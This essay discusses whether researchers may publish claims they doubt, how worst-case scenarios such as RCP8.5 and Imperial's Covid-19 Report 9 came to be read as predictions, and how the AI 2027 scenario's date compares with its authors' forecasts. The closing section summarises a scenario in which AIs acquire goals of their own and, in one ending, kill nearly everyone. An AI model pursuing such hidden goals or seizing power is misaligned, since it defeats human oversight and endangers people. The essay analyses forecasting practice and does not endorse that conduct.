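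Zach Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019) recommends a different attitude. As Fleisher describes it, a philosopher should defend her *inclination*, which is how a question looks to her when she sets aside what everyone else thinks. She may not believe the resulting view once she takes the disagreement into account, but it is sincerely hers. Pooling inclinations can also make a group more accurate. If five people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly and judge independently, their majority is right about 68 per cent of the time, whereas if four of them defer to the fifth, the group is right only 60 per cent of the time. Fleisher would treat an inclination as one more reason for endorsing a theory. He thinks a researcher can sincerely assert a theory she takes up only because nobody else will, but on Barnett's view she can't unless the theory also looks right to her.

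### Publishing without belief

Alexandra Plakias argued in 2019 that philosophers may publish claims they do not believe, without telling anyone and without holding some other attitude in place of belief. Sarıhan (2022) discusses her three cases in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*. In the first, an author hoaxes a journal with a claim he finds obviously false. In the second, an author answers an objection to nonnaturalism, a theory about the nature of morality, and titles the article "A Defence of Nonnaturalism" although he finds the theory implausible on other grounds. In the third, an author suspects that her own argument is unsound. Plakias was mainly concerned that a rule requiring belief would unfairly hold back modest authors, who treat other people's disagreement as a reason for doubt, and favour arrogant ones, who don't.

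Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, answers the objection that modest authors can make modest claims with the example of Rayna, a conscientious but insecure graduate student who publishes a dissertation chapter because her adviser suggests it. Critics attack the chapter, and she loses what confidence she had in it, but she keeps defending it because her new job depends on it. Her argument is correct. Someone who doubts her evidence can write "the evidence suggests", but Rayna doubts her own judgement, including her judgement of how strong the evidence is, so she is no better placed to choose the hedge than to choose the claim. Plakias hopes that publishing will help people like her build the confidence they lack.

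Rayna's doubts, like the grief and prejudice behind selfless assertions, are weak evidence of whether her claim is true. Her case is sympathetic, but it does not excuse an author who could say exactly what is wrong with the argument.

### Conclusions that need not be true, justified or believed

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, extend the case to natural science. They discuss *public avowals*, the claims scientists make to each other in papers, talks and posters. Their imaginary scientist, Zahra, has worked carefully on a new hypothesis for months. She knows the existing research is, on balance, against it, and she doesn't think she has proved it, but she advocates it in her abstract and talks anyway. The reviewers are sceptical too but think the paper worth publishing, and later research shows the hypothesis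 is false. Dang and Bright hold that Zahra behaved exactly as a scientist should.

They give William Henry Bragg as a real example of someone like Zahra. From 1907 he argued that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together, when most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether. His rival Charles Barkla had evidence that Bragg could not explain. In 1912 other physicists diffracted X-rays through crystals, which would have been impossible if the rays were such particles. The quarrel was still productive. Bragg had been working with high-energy rays and Barkla with low-energy ones, and physicists learned from their opposite results that the way one produces X-rays affects their energy. Both men later won Nobel prizes.

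Bragg's case shows that a false theory can do a lot of good even when the evidence is against it, but it gives weaker support to the claim that scientists publish what they disbelieve. Dang and Bright rely on a 1910 letter in which he called his theory the best model available and said he had "no right to claim more". But the boldest statement they quote, that his experiments "almost surely" proved X-rays to be material, dates from 1908, and he may have become less sure by the time he wrote the letter. Buckwalter (2022), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, points out that even the 1908 statement is hedged, and suggests that Bragg was trying to keep his claims in line with his beliefs.

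Apart from the Bragg case, Dang and Bright argue that when a field divides its labour among competing theories, most of those theories must be false, so a rule against publishing falsehoods would stop the work. A rule requiring justification has the same problem if the author must count all her evidence, including her field's record. A psychologist whose experiment clearly supported a surprising effect may also know that many such results fail when others repeat the experiments. A rule requiring only belief would favour scientists who had never heard of this record or who thought themselves exceptions to it, and Dang and Bright think no good institution can demand such ignorance or arrogance of its members.

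Dang and Bright propose their own rule. A scientist may avow a conclusion if her own study, properly conducted, and the earlier literature her field requires her to consider would together justify her in believing it. This rule lets the psychologist publish. It is less clear that it lets Zahra or Bragg publish, since both knew of strong contrary results that a field would presumably require its members to consider. The answer depends on how much of the literature scientists must take into account, which Dang and Bright leave to each field.

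### Trust, carelessness and trolling

Sarıhan objects to what these authors leave out. An author who does not believe her claim usually has a reason. Some reasons are trivial, such as a general conviction that nobody should believe any philosophical theory. Substantive reasons bear on whether the particular claim is true, and an author who conceals one is withholding evidence. In one of Sarıhan's examples, a philosopher thinks a popular objection to interrogation by torture fails but better objections succeed. She leaves out the better ones because they would make her article longer and easier to attack, and she titles the article "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture".

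Plakias replies that readers don't need to know what an author believes. Journals hide authors' names from reviewers so that reviewers judge the argument. If a reviewer recommends a paper and then learns that its author has just published the opposite view, he should be surprised, but he shouldn't change his verdict. Readers do trust authors to have read the literature and gathered data properly, but an author can do both without believing her conclusion.

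This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an author's belief is itself evidence. It doesn't answer Sarıhan, who agrees that bare disbelief is irrelevant but objects that the author leaves out the reasons for it. Reviewers can only judge the argument in front of them, so blind review won't reveal a decisive objection that only the author has thought of.

Buckwalter worries that authors who don't believe their claims will argue for them badly. People form beliefs in response to evidence, he says, so papers whose authors believe them should contain fewer falsehoods. He also says that people seeking credit or promotion could abuse advocacy without belief. Plakias answers that having to defend a position can make people more convinced of it and worse at spotting its flaws. Fleisher suspects that a belief requirement would make matters worse, by giving ambitious authors a motive to talk themselves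 into their conclusions.

Basu (2024), in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, sides with Buckwalter, arguing that academics face much the same pressures that lead journalists to spread misinformation. She cites a study of biomedical abstracts in which positive words such as "novel" and "groundbreaking" became 880 per cent more frequent between 1974 and 2015. This is good evidence of hype, but it doesn't show whether the researchers believed what they wrote. Neither side has data comparing the work of researchers who believe their conclusions with the work of those who don't, so both sides' claims about carelessness are, for now, plausible guesses.

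Trolling is easier to deal with. Buckwalter thinks nothing would destroy public trust in research faster than making hoaxes normal. Plakias defended hoaxers in 2019 but has since conceded that they do wrong. She now says they are at fault for passing off a parody as research, which differs from keeping quiet about one's doubts. Fleisher's account rules out hoaxes more directly, since nobody can endorse a claim they know to be false.

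### Which statements must an author believe?

Buckwalter does not think authors must believe every sentence they print. People assume things for the sake of argument, round numbers off and use idealised models, and their readers know it. He gives a tentative list of what they should believe:

- the central thesis, or the paper's main contribution;
- the main pieces of evidence for it;
- the account of how the researchers collected and analysed that evidence;
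- the description of instruments and procedures;
- the descriptions of other people's views;
- that all of this meets the standards of the field.

Fleisher could accept nearly all of this, because readers take most of the items on trust. He and Buckwalter disagree about the thesis, but even there Buckwalter lets an author publish almost anything once she has qualified it. The author who answered the objection to nonnaturalism may claim to have answered it. Someone unsure whether we live in a computer simulation may write that the chances are about even, as one article in *Scientific American* did. Co-authors who disagree can weaken the claim until all of them accept it.

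Plakias thinks the line between evidence and advocacy is hard to draw in practice. A student may accept on trust that a historical figure was a moral realist, while an expert reads the same sentence as an invitation to argue. She also doubts that hedged papers succeed as well as bold ones, and says an answer of "about even" was interesting only because other people had already said "yes". She may be right about what journals reward, but that only gives authors a reason to prefer bold sentences and doesn't help their readers.

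Dang and Bright admit that scientists could hedge every conclusion, or say outright that they are putting a claim forward for others to test. They think this is unnecessary if readers understand what kind of claim a paper's conclusion is. The hedge is then silent, like the one Milić attributed to Stella, but it is more likely to work here because specialists reading a specialist journal can supply the missing words.

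### Readers who do not know the convention

These defences rest on a shared understanding of what publication signals. Fleisher says that an advocate deceives nobody because, in a conversation that is working properly, everyone expects her to endorse her theory and no more. It is uncertain how many researchers expect this. In *Philosophers argue that scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed* (2021), a post on the blog Sandwalk, a scientist reacts with dismay to Dang and Bright and says that they are abandoning standards "we scientists used to think are essential". One blog post is weak evidence, but Buckwalter notes that nobody has systematically investigated what the various fields accept.

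People outside research mostly lack this understanding. In an essay for Nautilus, Dang and Bright observe that many people expect published results to be true and justified, and expect the researchers at least to believe them. A legislator who reads in Larson's paper that genomics and archaeology "reveal" a dual origin will reasonably take this as an expert telling him what happened. Among biologists, Susan's objection keeps Gerry's claim out of the common ground. The legislator doesn't hear her objection and couldn't make it himself, so he takes the claim for granted and may repeat it in a speech.

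Dang and Bright warn that a layperson who follows the specialist journals will meet many contradictory conclusions and may decide that scientists often report falsehoods. He might then mistakenly discount the reports that scientists write for laypeople, such as the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Dang and Bright say these reports must meet a different standard from journal articles.

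A commenter on the newsletter Psychiatry at the Margins accuses Dang and Bright of ignoring the ethical consequences of their thesis. The commenter cites the paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The paper covered twelve children, had no control group and drew speculative conclusions. The press publicised it widely, and vaccination rates began to fall because parents were afraid, although epidemiologists soon refuted the link. The paper turned out to be fraudulent, and Dang and Bright exclude fraud, so the case is not a fair test of their rule. But the parents did not know about the fraud when they stopped vaccinating, so an honest paper with the same tentative conclusion could have frightened them just as much.

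Fleisher recognises the danger that a claim will reach people the speaker did not have in mind, which he calls context collapse. He thinks the benefits of open advocacy outweigh some confusion, and he wants the public to learn how journals and conferences differ from settings where researchers address outsiders. Dang and Bright likewise ask for different standards when scientists advise policy-makers. Both proposals work when a researcher knows whom she is addressing, but they help less with a paper that anyone can download, because its author is not there when a legislator reads it.

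Sarıhan imagines reviewing a persuasive article against pandemic lockdowns for a journal that influential public intellectuals read, and finding a footnote at the end: "I do not believe the claim I have defended in this article." A specialist would want to know why. For a journalist or a legislator, the footnote alone would be more useful than most of the article, because it would keep them from taking the conclusion as the author's considered advice. Larson gave the public a number, which is better than a bare disclaimer, but only because a journalist asked him for it. A researcher who expects readers from outside her field can put such a number in the abstract.

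## Climate and epidemic worst cases taken for predictions

In 2011 a group of researchers published four pathways for the world's greenhouse gas emissions so that climate modellers could all run their models on the same inputs. They included a note, which outside readers need, that the pathways should not be read as forecasts and had no likelihoods attached. The note had little effect. Over the next decade hundreds of papers called the highest pathway, RCP8.5, "business as usual", and in 2026 the president of the United States announced that it had been a false prediction.

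In March 2020, people also mistook a worst case from epidemiologists at Imperial College London for a prediction, but this took days instead of years. The epidemiologists had calculated how many people Covid-19 would kill if nobody did anything to stop it, and had said that such inaction was unlikely. In both cases somebody dropped the condition before the number reached the public, though it was a different sort of person each time.

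### The making of RCP8.5

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". The number in each pathway's name is its *radiative forcing* in 2100, in watts per square metre, which measures how much extra heat greenhouse gases and other influences trap compared with pre-industrial times. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes how the developers reviewed 324 published scenarios, found 37 that met their criteria, and chose forcing levels of 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5. The levels had to be far enough apart for climate models to give distinguishable results. The developers also wanted an even number of pathways so that there would be no clear middle one, presumably to keep readers from taking it for the best guess, but many readers took the highest one for the best guess.

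RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs designed as a *no-policy baseline*, a projection of emissions that assumes governments do nothing to limit climate change. Researchers use baselines to measure what policy could achieve. Many baselines exist because population, economic growth and coal prices could all vary in a world without climate policy. RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of the baselines then in the literature.

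*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) sets out the assumptions behind its high emissions. The population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, and countries rely on their own fuel because they trade little energy or technology. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by 0.5 per cent a year, half the historical rate. Over a century, that is a fall of about 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent at the historical rate. Coal use rises almost tenfold and yearly greenhouse gas emissions triple. The scenario does include laws against air pollution, since many countries already had them, so even "no policy" involved choosing which policies to leave out.

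These assumptions looked less strange in 2011 than they do now. Global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30 per cent in ten years and coal use by nearly half, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) recall in *Factcheck*. The pathway was extreme because it needed so many assumptions to hold at once. In Zeke Hausfather's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (2019), Detlef van Vuuren, who led the overview of the four pathways, explains that a forcing of 6 or 7 can come about in many ways, but 8.5 needs a particular combination, such as high population growth and a lot of coal.

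RCP8.5's place at the 90th percentile of scenarios is easily mistaken for a probability. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that modellers never designed the scenarios to be equally likely, so ranking in the top tenth does not mean a one-in-ten chance. If five more teams had studied a coal boom, RCP8.5 would have moved down the ranking without becoming any more probable. So in 2011 its makers had not said how likely it was, even in a world without climate policy.

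### How it became "business as usual"

The phrase came from the team that developed RCP8.5. Riahi and colleagues called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario" in their conclusions. Energy modellers call baseline scenarios "business as usual", and the team meant that RCP8.5 was a high one. To most other people the phrase means what will happen if we carry on as we are. Keywan Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. Van Vuuren told him that RCP8.5 "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario", which is hard to reconcile with the wording of Riahi's paper, although it fits the overview that both men co-authored.

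Emissions could reach the level in RCP8.5 if governments adopted no climate policy and if population, technology and coal all turned out unfavourably. The label "business as usual" covers only the first condition. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reef research, calls RCP8.5 "business-as-usual" and explains that it assumes nobody will try to cut emissions. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* says it was meant to show policy makers a "business as usual" world with little or no mitigation. Both are right about the missing policy, which makes the mistake hard to spot. But a reader will conclude that a world without climate policy gets RCP8.5, and the baselines gave no reason to expect that.

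A shortage of alternatives helped the label spread. The four pathways were a stopgap until researchers could finish a fuller set with consistent social and economic assumptions. They had hoped to have that set in time for the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but it arrived in 2017. Until then, scientists studying reefs or harvests had only one standard pathway for a world without climate policy. That pathway also suited their work because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variability. Glen Peters, an energy researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers still understood why their colleagues had developed the pathways.

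The IPCC's 2014 synthesis report accurately placed scenarios without additional efforts to cut emissions between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. The US government's 2018 National Climate Assessment fairly called RCP8.5 the "higher scenario", but it estimated the benefits of cutting emissions by comparing damages under RCP8.5 with those under RCP4.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues had warned in 2011 against treating the difference between two pathways as the effect of climate policy, because separate teams had built the pathways on different assumptions.

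There is little sign that a preference for frightening baselines drove the mislabelling, though some scientists may have had one, and the climatologist Stephen Schneider had long before described the tension between being honest and being effective. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) blames the mislabelling partly on a breakdown in communication between the people who build emissions scenarios and the people who feed them into climate models. That seems right, and it makes other researchers mostly responsible, though the authors who supplied the phrase share some of the blame.

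### The quarrel over the label

In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters published a comment in *Nature* asking colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Clean energy had become much cheaper, and world coal use had stopped growing after about 2014. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, the high-emissions pathway. Hausfather and Peters thought the world was more likely heading for about 3°C of warming by 2100 than for the 4 or 5°C associated with RCP8.5.

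Experts disagreed on how improbable RCP8.5 was. In his 2019 article, Hausfather cited a forthcoming survey of energy experts who gave it a 5 per cent chance among possible no-policy futures. He also cited a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35 per cent. Both figures are below 50 per cent, so neither justifies calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" in the ordinary sense.

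In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was content to see the phrase "business as usual" go but did not think dropping it would change much of substance. He seems to underestimate its effect, because the phrase influences which of four futures readers expect, regardless of how the numbers are used in climate models.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the pathway itself. Because warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, they compared cumulative emissions and found RCP8.5 within one per cent of the historical record. They also found it the best match out to mid-century under current and stated policies, and called its emissions in 2100 "still highly plausible". Woodwell Climate Research Center, where Schwalm and Duffy worked, presented these findings on its web page as an answer to people who had dismissed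 the scenario as alarmist.

The match with the past is real but doesn't show much about 2100. The four pathways start from the same place and take decades to separate, so fifteen years of totals barely distinguish them. Hausfather and Peters also replied that much of the agreement came from land use emissions, which had been higher than in RCP8.5, while fossil fuel emissions had been lower. Over the past decade, according to McSweeney and colleagues, global emissions have followed RCP4.5 more closely. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy had a stronger case for recommending RCP8.5 to assess physical risks up to 2050. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall has good reason to consider a high case without taking a view on coal use in 2100.

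### An executive order, a retirement and a post

The White House's May 2025 executive order "Restoring gold-standard science" cited RCP8.5 as one example of how the previous government had used scientific information "in a highly misleading manner". The order described the pathway as a worst case based on "highly unlikely assumptions", such as coal use exceeding estimates of recoverable reserves, and said scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

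All of that has support in the scientific literature. The complaint against the agencies was weaker, because the White House objected to their using RCP8.5 to assess the potential effects of a "higher" warming scenario, which is a proper use of a high scenario. It could have made a better case by citing the 2018 assessment's comparison of damages, which did use RCP8.5 to represent a world that fails to act. As written, the order used a sound criticism of a label against the practice of studying bad outcomes.

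The scenario's developers retired it the following year. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues describe the scenarios for the next round of climate models in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026). They judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the direct successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent emission trends. On 16 May 2026, Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had "just admitted" that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

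The IPCC had admitted nothing. McSweeney and colleagues explain that it neither develops climate scenarios nor decides when to retire them. The New York Post and the Daily Caller nevertheless repeated versions of the story that said the IPCC had revised its work. By this point, the story no longer mentioned that the scenario described only one possible future or that it assumed no climate policy, and it treated the scenario as a prediction.

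McSweeney and colleagues reply that scenarios are not predictions. That is true of RCP8.5 as its creators presented it, but less true of its use in the hundreds of papers that called it "business as usual", because scientists who use that label are telling readers what to expect if policy doesn't change. Trump's post was false, but researchers had made it easier to believe by using the label for a decade.

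The new set has seven scenarios with plain names, from "high" down to "low-to-negative". Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran old and new sets through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | Assumption about policy | Carbon dioxide in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Warming in 2100 (central estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (previous set) | no climate policy | about 126 | 4.7°C |
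| High | governments roll back current policies | 55 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2.9°C |

The top of the range has fallen for the first time in four generations of scenarios. The new set also omits a no-policy baseline. Its scenarios start from policies already in force and vary by whether governments strengthen, keep or weaken them.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, arguing that the available methods need subjective judgements that the field does not share. They do say more about likelihood than they did in 2011. They require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in between. They admit that their judgement of plausibility assumes that climate damage doesn't disturb the economy, an assumption that matters most for the high scenario.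 They warn readers not to treat "medium" as the most likely case, but many probably will. That mistake should do less harm this time, since van Vuuren thinks the world is heading for 2.5 to 3°C.

A lower emissions scenario does not rule out severe warming. Scientists are unsure how strongly the climate will respond, so the range around the high scenario's central estimate is 2.6 to 4.4°C. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

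### Report 9

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London published their ninth report on Covid-19. They simulated an epidemic in which each infected person at first infects 2.4 others and about 0.9 per cent of those infected die. They calculated that 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause.

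Simple arithmetic gives a number close to the British figure. If 81 per cent of 65 million people catch a disease that kills 0.9 per cent of them, about 470,000 die. The full model, which simulated households, schools and workplaces, gave somewhat more. Ferguson and his colleagues labelled their figure better than RCP8.5 ever was, by stating the condition next to the number and saying that they did not expect the condition to hold.

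The no-response figure was only a starting point for the report, which was meant to compare two groups of policies. *Mitigation* meant isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping the elderly away from other people. It would roughly halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, but intensive care units would still face many times more patients than they could treat. *Suppression* added distancing for the whole population and, in its strictest form, the closure of schools and universities. It would reduce British deaths over two years to tens of thousands or fewer, if governments could keep reimposing the measures until a vaccine arrived.

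On the day the report appeared, the British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact, and the White House issued distancing guidelines, which the New York Times linked to the report. The British government ordered a lockdown a week later.

On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with the lockdown in place, he expected British deaths to stay below about 20,000. Commentators said he had slashed his forecast. The next day Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's coronavirus response, told reporters that the British researchers had adjusted their number from half a million to 20,000. The lower number assumed a lockdown and the higher one did not, a condition Birx had lost track of within ten days of the report's publication. Ferguson answered that he had made no such revision, and that if anything the virus now looked slightly more transmissible.

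Trump recognised that Ferguson's figure of 2.2 million deaths assumed no control measures, and he claimed that his administration had saved up to two million lives. But the figure also assumed that people would not change their behaviour on their own. People who see their neighbours dying will stay at home without being told to, so some of the credit for the lives saved is theirs.

Critics who later called Report 9 a failed forecast usually cited the 510,000 deaths, a figure that can't be checked against the outcome because its condition never held. The forecast of 20,000 assumed a lockdown, which did happen, and by early June Britain had recorded more than 40,000 deaths. Ferguson was therefore too optimistic in that forecast, though his critics accused him of being too pessimistic.

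The critics' best evidence came from Sweden, which kept most shops and primary schools open. In April 2020 Jasmine Gardner and colleagues used a model based on Imperial's to estimate that the Swedish strategy would lead to about 96,000 deaths. Sweden had roughly 10,000 by the end of the year. The economic historian Phillip Magness used the gap to argue against the Imperial model. Ferguson's team had not made that estimate, but the comparison is a fair kind of test because Sweden followed something like the policy in question. One likely reason the estimate was too high is that Swedes changed their behaviour far more than the modellers had allowed for. Ferguson and his colleagues had excluded such changes by assumption, so the Swedish result doesn't falsify the 510,000, though it does make that number a poor guide to what would have happened if the British government had done nothing.

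### The reasonable worst-case scenario

British officials call the figures they plan around the *reasonable worst-case scenario*. The government's National Risk Register defines this as the worst plausible form a risk could take, excluding highly unlikely variations. Hospitals and councils use it to decide how many beds and mortuary places to prepare. It is not a prediction, as officials regularly point out.

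Officials call a worst case "reasonable" to mean that they have left out the wildest possibilities, but a member of the public could easily think it means the outcome is reasonable to expect.

During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, planners assumed for their worst case that 30 per cent of the population would fall ill and that 0.35 per cent of those would die. In a population of about 61 million, that comes to roughly 65,000 deaths. Their lowest assumptions gave about 3,100. Headlines in July featured the 65,000. The planners cut it to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as evidence came in, and 457 people eventually died. In 2011, a parliamentary committee reviewing the episode asked the government to tell the public the most probable scenario as well. The press had left out that the figure was a worst case, but the request was still sensible, because a journalist who has only a range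 of planning figures and doesn't know which outcome the experts expect will naturally print the largest.

Officials do not always label scenarios clearly either. In August 2019 the Sunday Times obtained the government's plans for leaving the European Union without a deal, and its reporter said her copy was titled "Base Scenario". A few weeks later ministers released a nearly identical document titled "Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions". Readers of the first version would think the government expected food and medicine shortages, whereas the second title presents them as a worst case.

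Early in 2020 the government's reasonable worst case for Covid-19 also had about 80 per cent of the population infected and around half a million dead, almost the same as Imperial's figure for an epidemic without any response. Ferguson's team was describing what would happen if nobody reacted, while the government was telling its planners what to be ready for. Because the numbers were so close, a newspaper reader had little chance of telling the two claims apart.

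### When a warning prompts action

Suppose the dam engineer finds a crack. She now thinks the dam has an 80 per cent chance of failing this spring if the authority leaves the reservoir at its current level, and a 5 per cent chance if the authority lowers it. A colleague thinks the crack is harmless and puts the chance at 5 per cent either way. The authority lowers the reservoir and the dam holds.

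The outcome is no evidence for either the engineer or her colleague, though he may feel vindicated. Once the water was down, they both gave a 95 per cent chance to what then happened. To learn who was right about the crack, one would need to know what the dam would have done with a full reservoir, and nobody found out because of the warning. The engineer also cannot count every quiet spring as proof that her warning worked, because then she could never turn out to be wrong.

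Other evidence can settle the matter, such as an inspection of the crack or the fate of a similar dam whose owners ignored the same advice. For Covid-19, later studies could test the assumed fatality rate, and countries with different policies offered rough comparisons. The British and American death tolls are not a test by themselves. More than 200,000 people eventually died with Covid-19 in Britain and more than a million in the United States. These totals are close to Imperial's figures for mitigation, but mostly by coincidence, because the deaths occurred over a longer period, with vaccines, new variants and several lockdowns.

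Climate scientists can't observe how much the world would have warmed without climate action. Hausfather, Peters and Forster call the question impossible to answer precisely, but they make a useful estimate. RCP8.5 gives about 1.7°C more warming in 2100 than the path that current policies imply. They credit progress on policy and technology with about 0.7°C of that gap, because the average no-policy baseline gives about 3.5°C, against 2.8°C for the preliminary version of the new medium scenario. The remaining 1°C was never a likely outcome, so it doesn't count as warming prevented. They add that their estimate is probably a little low, because the baselines they used already include some of the fall in clean energy costs.

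Even the 0.7°C is not simply the effect of warnings. American and European governments had supported solar power for decades, starting before climate was a major concern, and China invested heavily in making panels for export. Still, nine of ten climate scientists who spoke to the Associated Press for its *FACT FOCUS* (2026) said that RCP8.5 had been unlikely but plausible when it first came out, and that the boom in wind and solar power had changed this. If they are right, the fact that it didn't happen is a bad argument against having studied it, though still a good one against anyone who told the public that it would happen.

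Before the authority decides, the engineer can write down her figures for a full and a lowered reservoir, and what an inspector should find if the crack is as bad as she thinks. This record can protect her from both kinds of hindsight. If the inspector later finds sound concrete, she was wrong about the crack, even though the dam held.

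## AI 2027: a scenario set earlier than its authors' median forecasts

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes humans during 2027. Kokotajlo hoped readers would treat it as a forecast, whereas the developers of RCP8.5 had told readers not to treat their pathway as one. The front page of AI 2027 includes the sentence "Our goal is predictive accuracy." But he and his co-authors admitted in a footnote that, by their own estimates, AI would probably take longer to overtake humans, and people have argued ever since about whether the footnote was enough.

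### The story and its footnote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they are speeding up its algorithm research by half, and a year later they are close to doing all its programming. China steals the company's best model. OpenBrain's AIs then build better AIs, which build better ones still, and by December 2027 the company has *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. There are signs that the AIs have goals of their own. An employee quits and leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they press on, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months, just long enough to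 make the AIs safe.

The team called the scenario their "best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI, but said it showed "one of many possible futures". They added, in a note quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, that they were not trying to bring the scenario about and hoped it would not come true. In another footnote, which Kokotajlo quoted in a discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, they wrote that their "median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

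The footnote's "somewhat longer" meant 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging, was more direct. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

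### Mode, median and percentile

Suppose a forecaster gives some new technology these chances of arriving:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45%, spread thinly | |

The *mode*, the single most likely year for the technology to arrive, is 2027. The *median*, the year by which it has an even chance of having arrived, is 2029. The median is later because the technology can't arrive in the past but might take decades, so much of the probability falls in a long tail of later years.

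A *percentile* marks a position in the whole range of possible outcomes. Here, a story set in 2027 is faster than about 70 per cent of the futures the forecaster considers. Alexander's 80th percentile is a little more extreme, and means there is about a one in five chance that events move at least as fast as they do in the story.

This forecaster can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and also that the technology probably won't have arrived by the end of it. Which she ought to say depends on the question. If people want her to name a year, "2027" is as good an answer as "Claire" was in Mandelkern and Dorst's office lottery. If they want to know whether the technology will arrive by the end of 2027 or later, the better answer is "later", which she considers 70% likely. Dividing the future into different periods can change the mode but not the median. A legislator deciding how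 quickly to act has a question much closer to the second.

Other forecasts, like Kokotajlo's, peaked earlier than their medians. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites AGI forecasts from two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, that peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031.

The mode of a whole story is harder to identify. Lifland discussed this on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Suppose an astonishing event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. A writer who chooses the most likely outcome for each month of a two-year story will never include the event, though the chance of it never happening in that time is 0.97^24, or about 48 per cent. This method therefore produces a future with too few surprises.

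The team settled for making the story as plausible as they could at the level of detail they wanted, which meant including things they thought improbable. For instance, they had to give the AIs a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalls that they thought the set they chose had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. He also puts the chance that a *misaligned* AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would kill every human below 50 per cent. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story.

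### Whose best guess?

Kokotajlo set the story in 2027 because that was his median forecast for AGI when the project began in early 2024. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, gives Lifland's median at that point as 2038. Lifland wrote the first draft, in which AGI arrived eleven years before his own median.

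Over the following year Lifland's median came down to 2031. Kokotajlo's moved to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of modelling by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic. By then the scenario was nearly finished. Kokotajlo says that the team considered setting everything a year later but decided against it, because rewriting would have taken a lot of time without changing the implications. They would have done it if the modelling had made 2027 look implausible. Alexander said they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and the date "would be annoying to change".

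This seems a fair excuse for keeping the 2027 date. A government that should prepare for AGI in 2027 should also prepare for it in 2028, and a writer who rewrote a complicated plot every time their median forecast shifted might never publish. It does not excuse the vague label, which would have been quick to fix.

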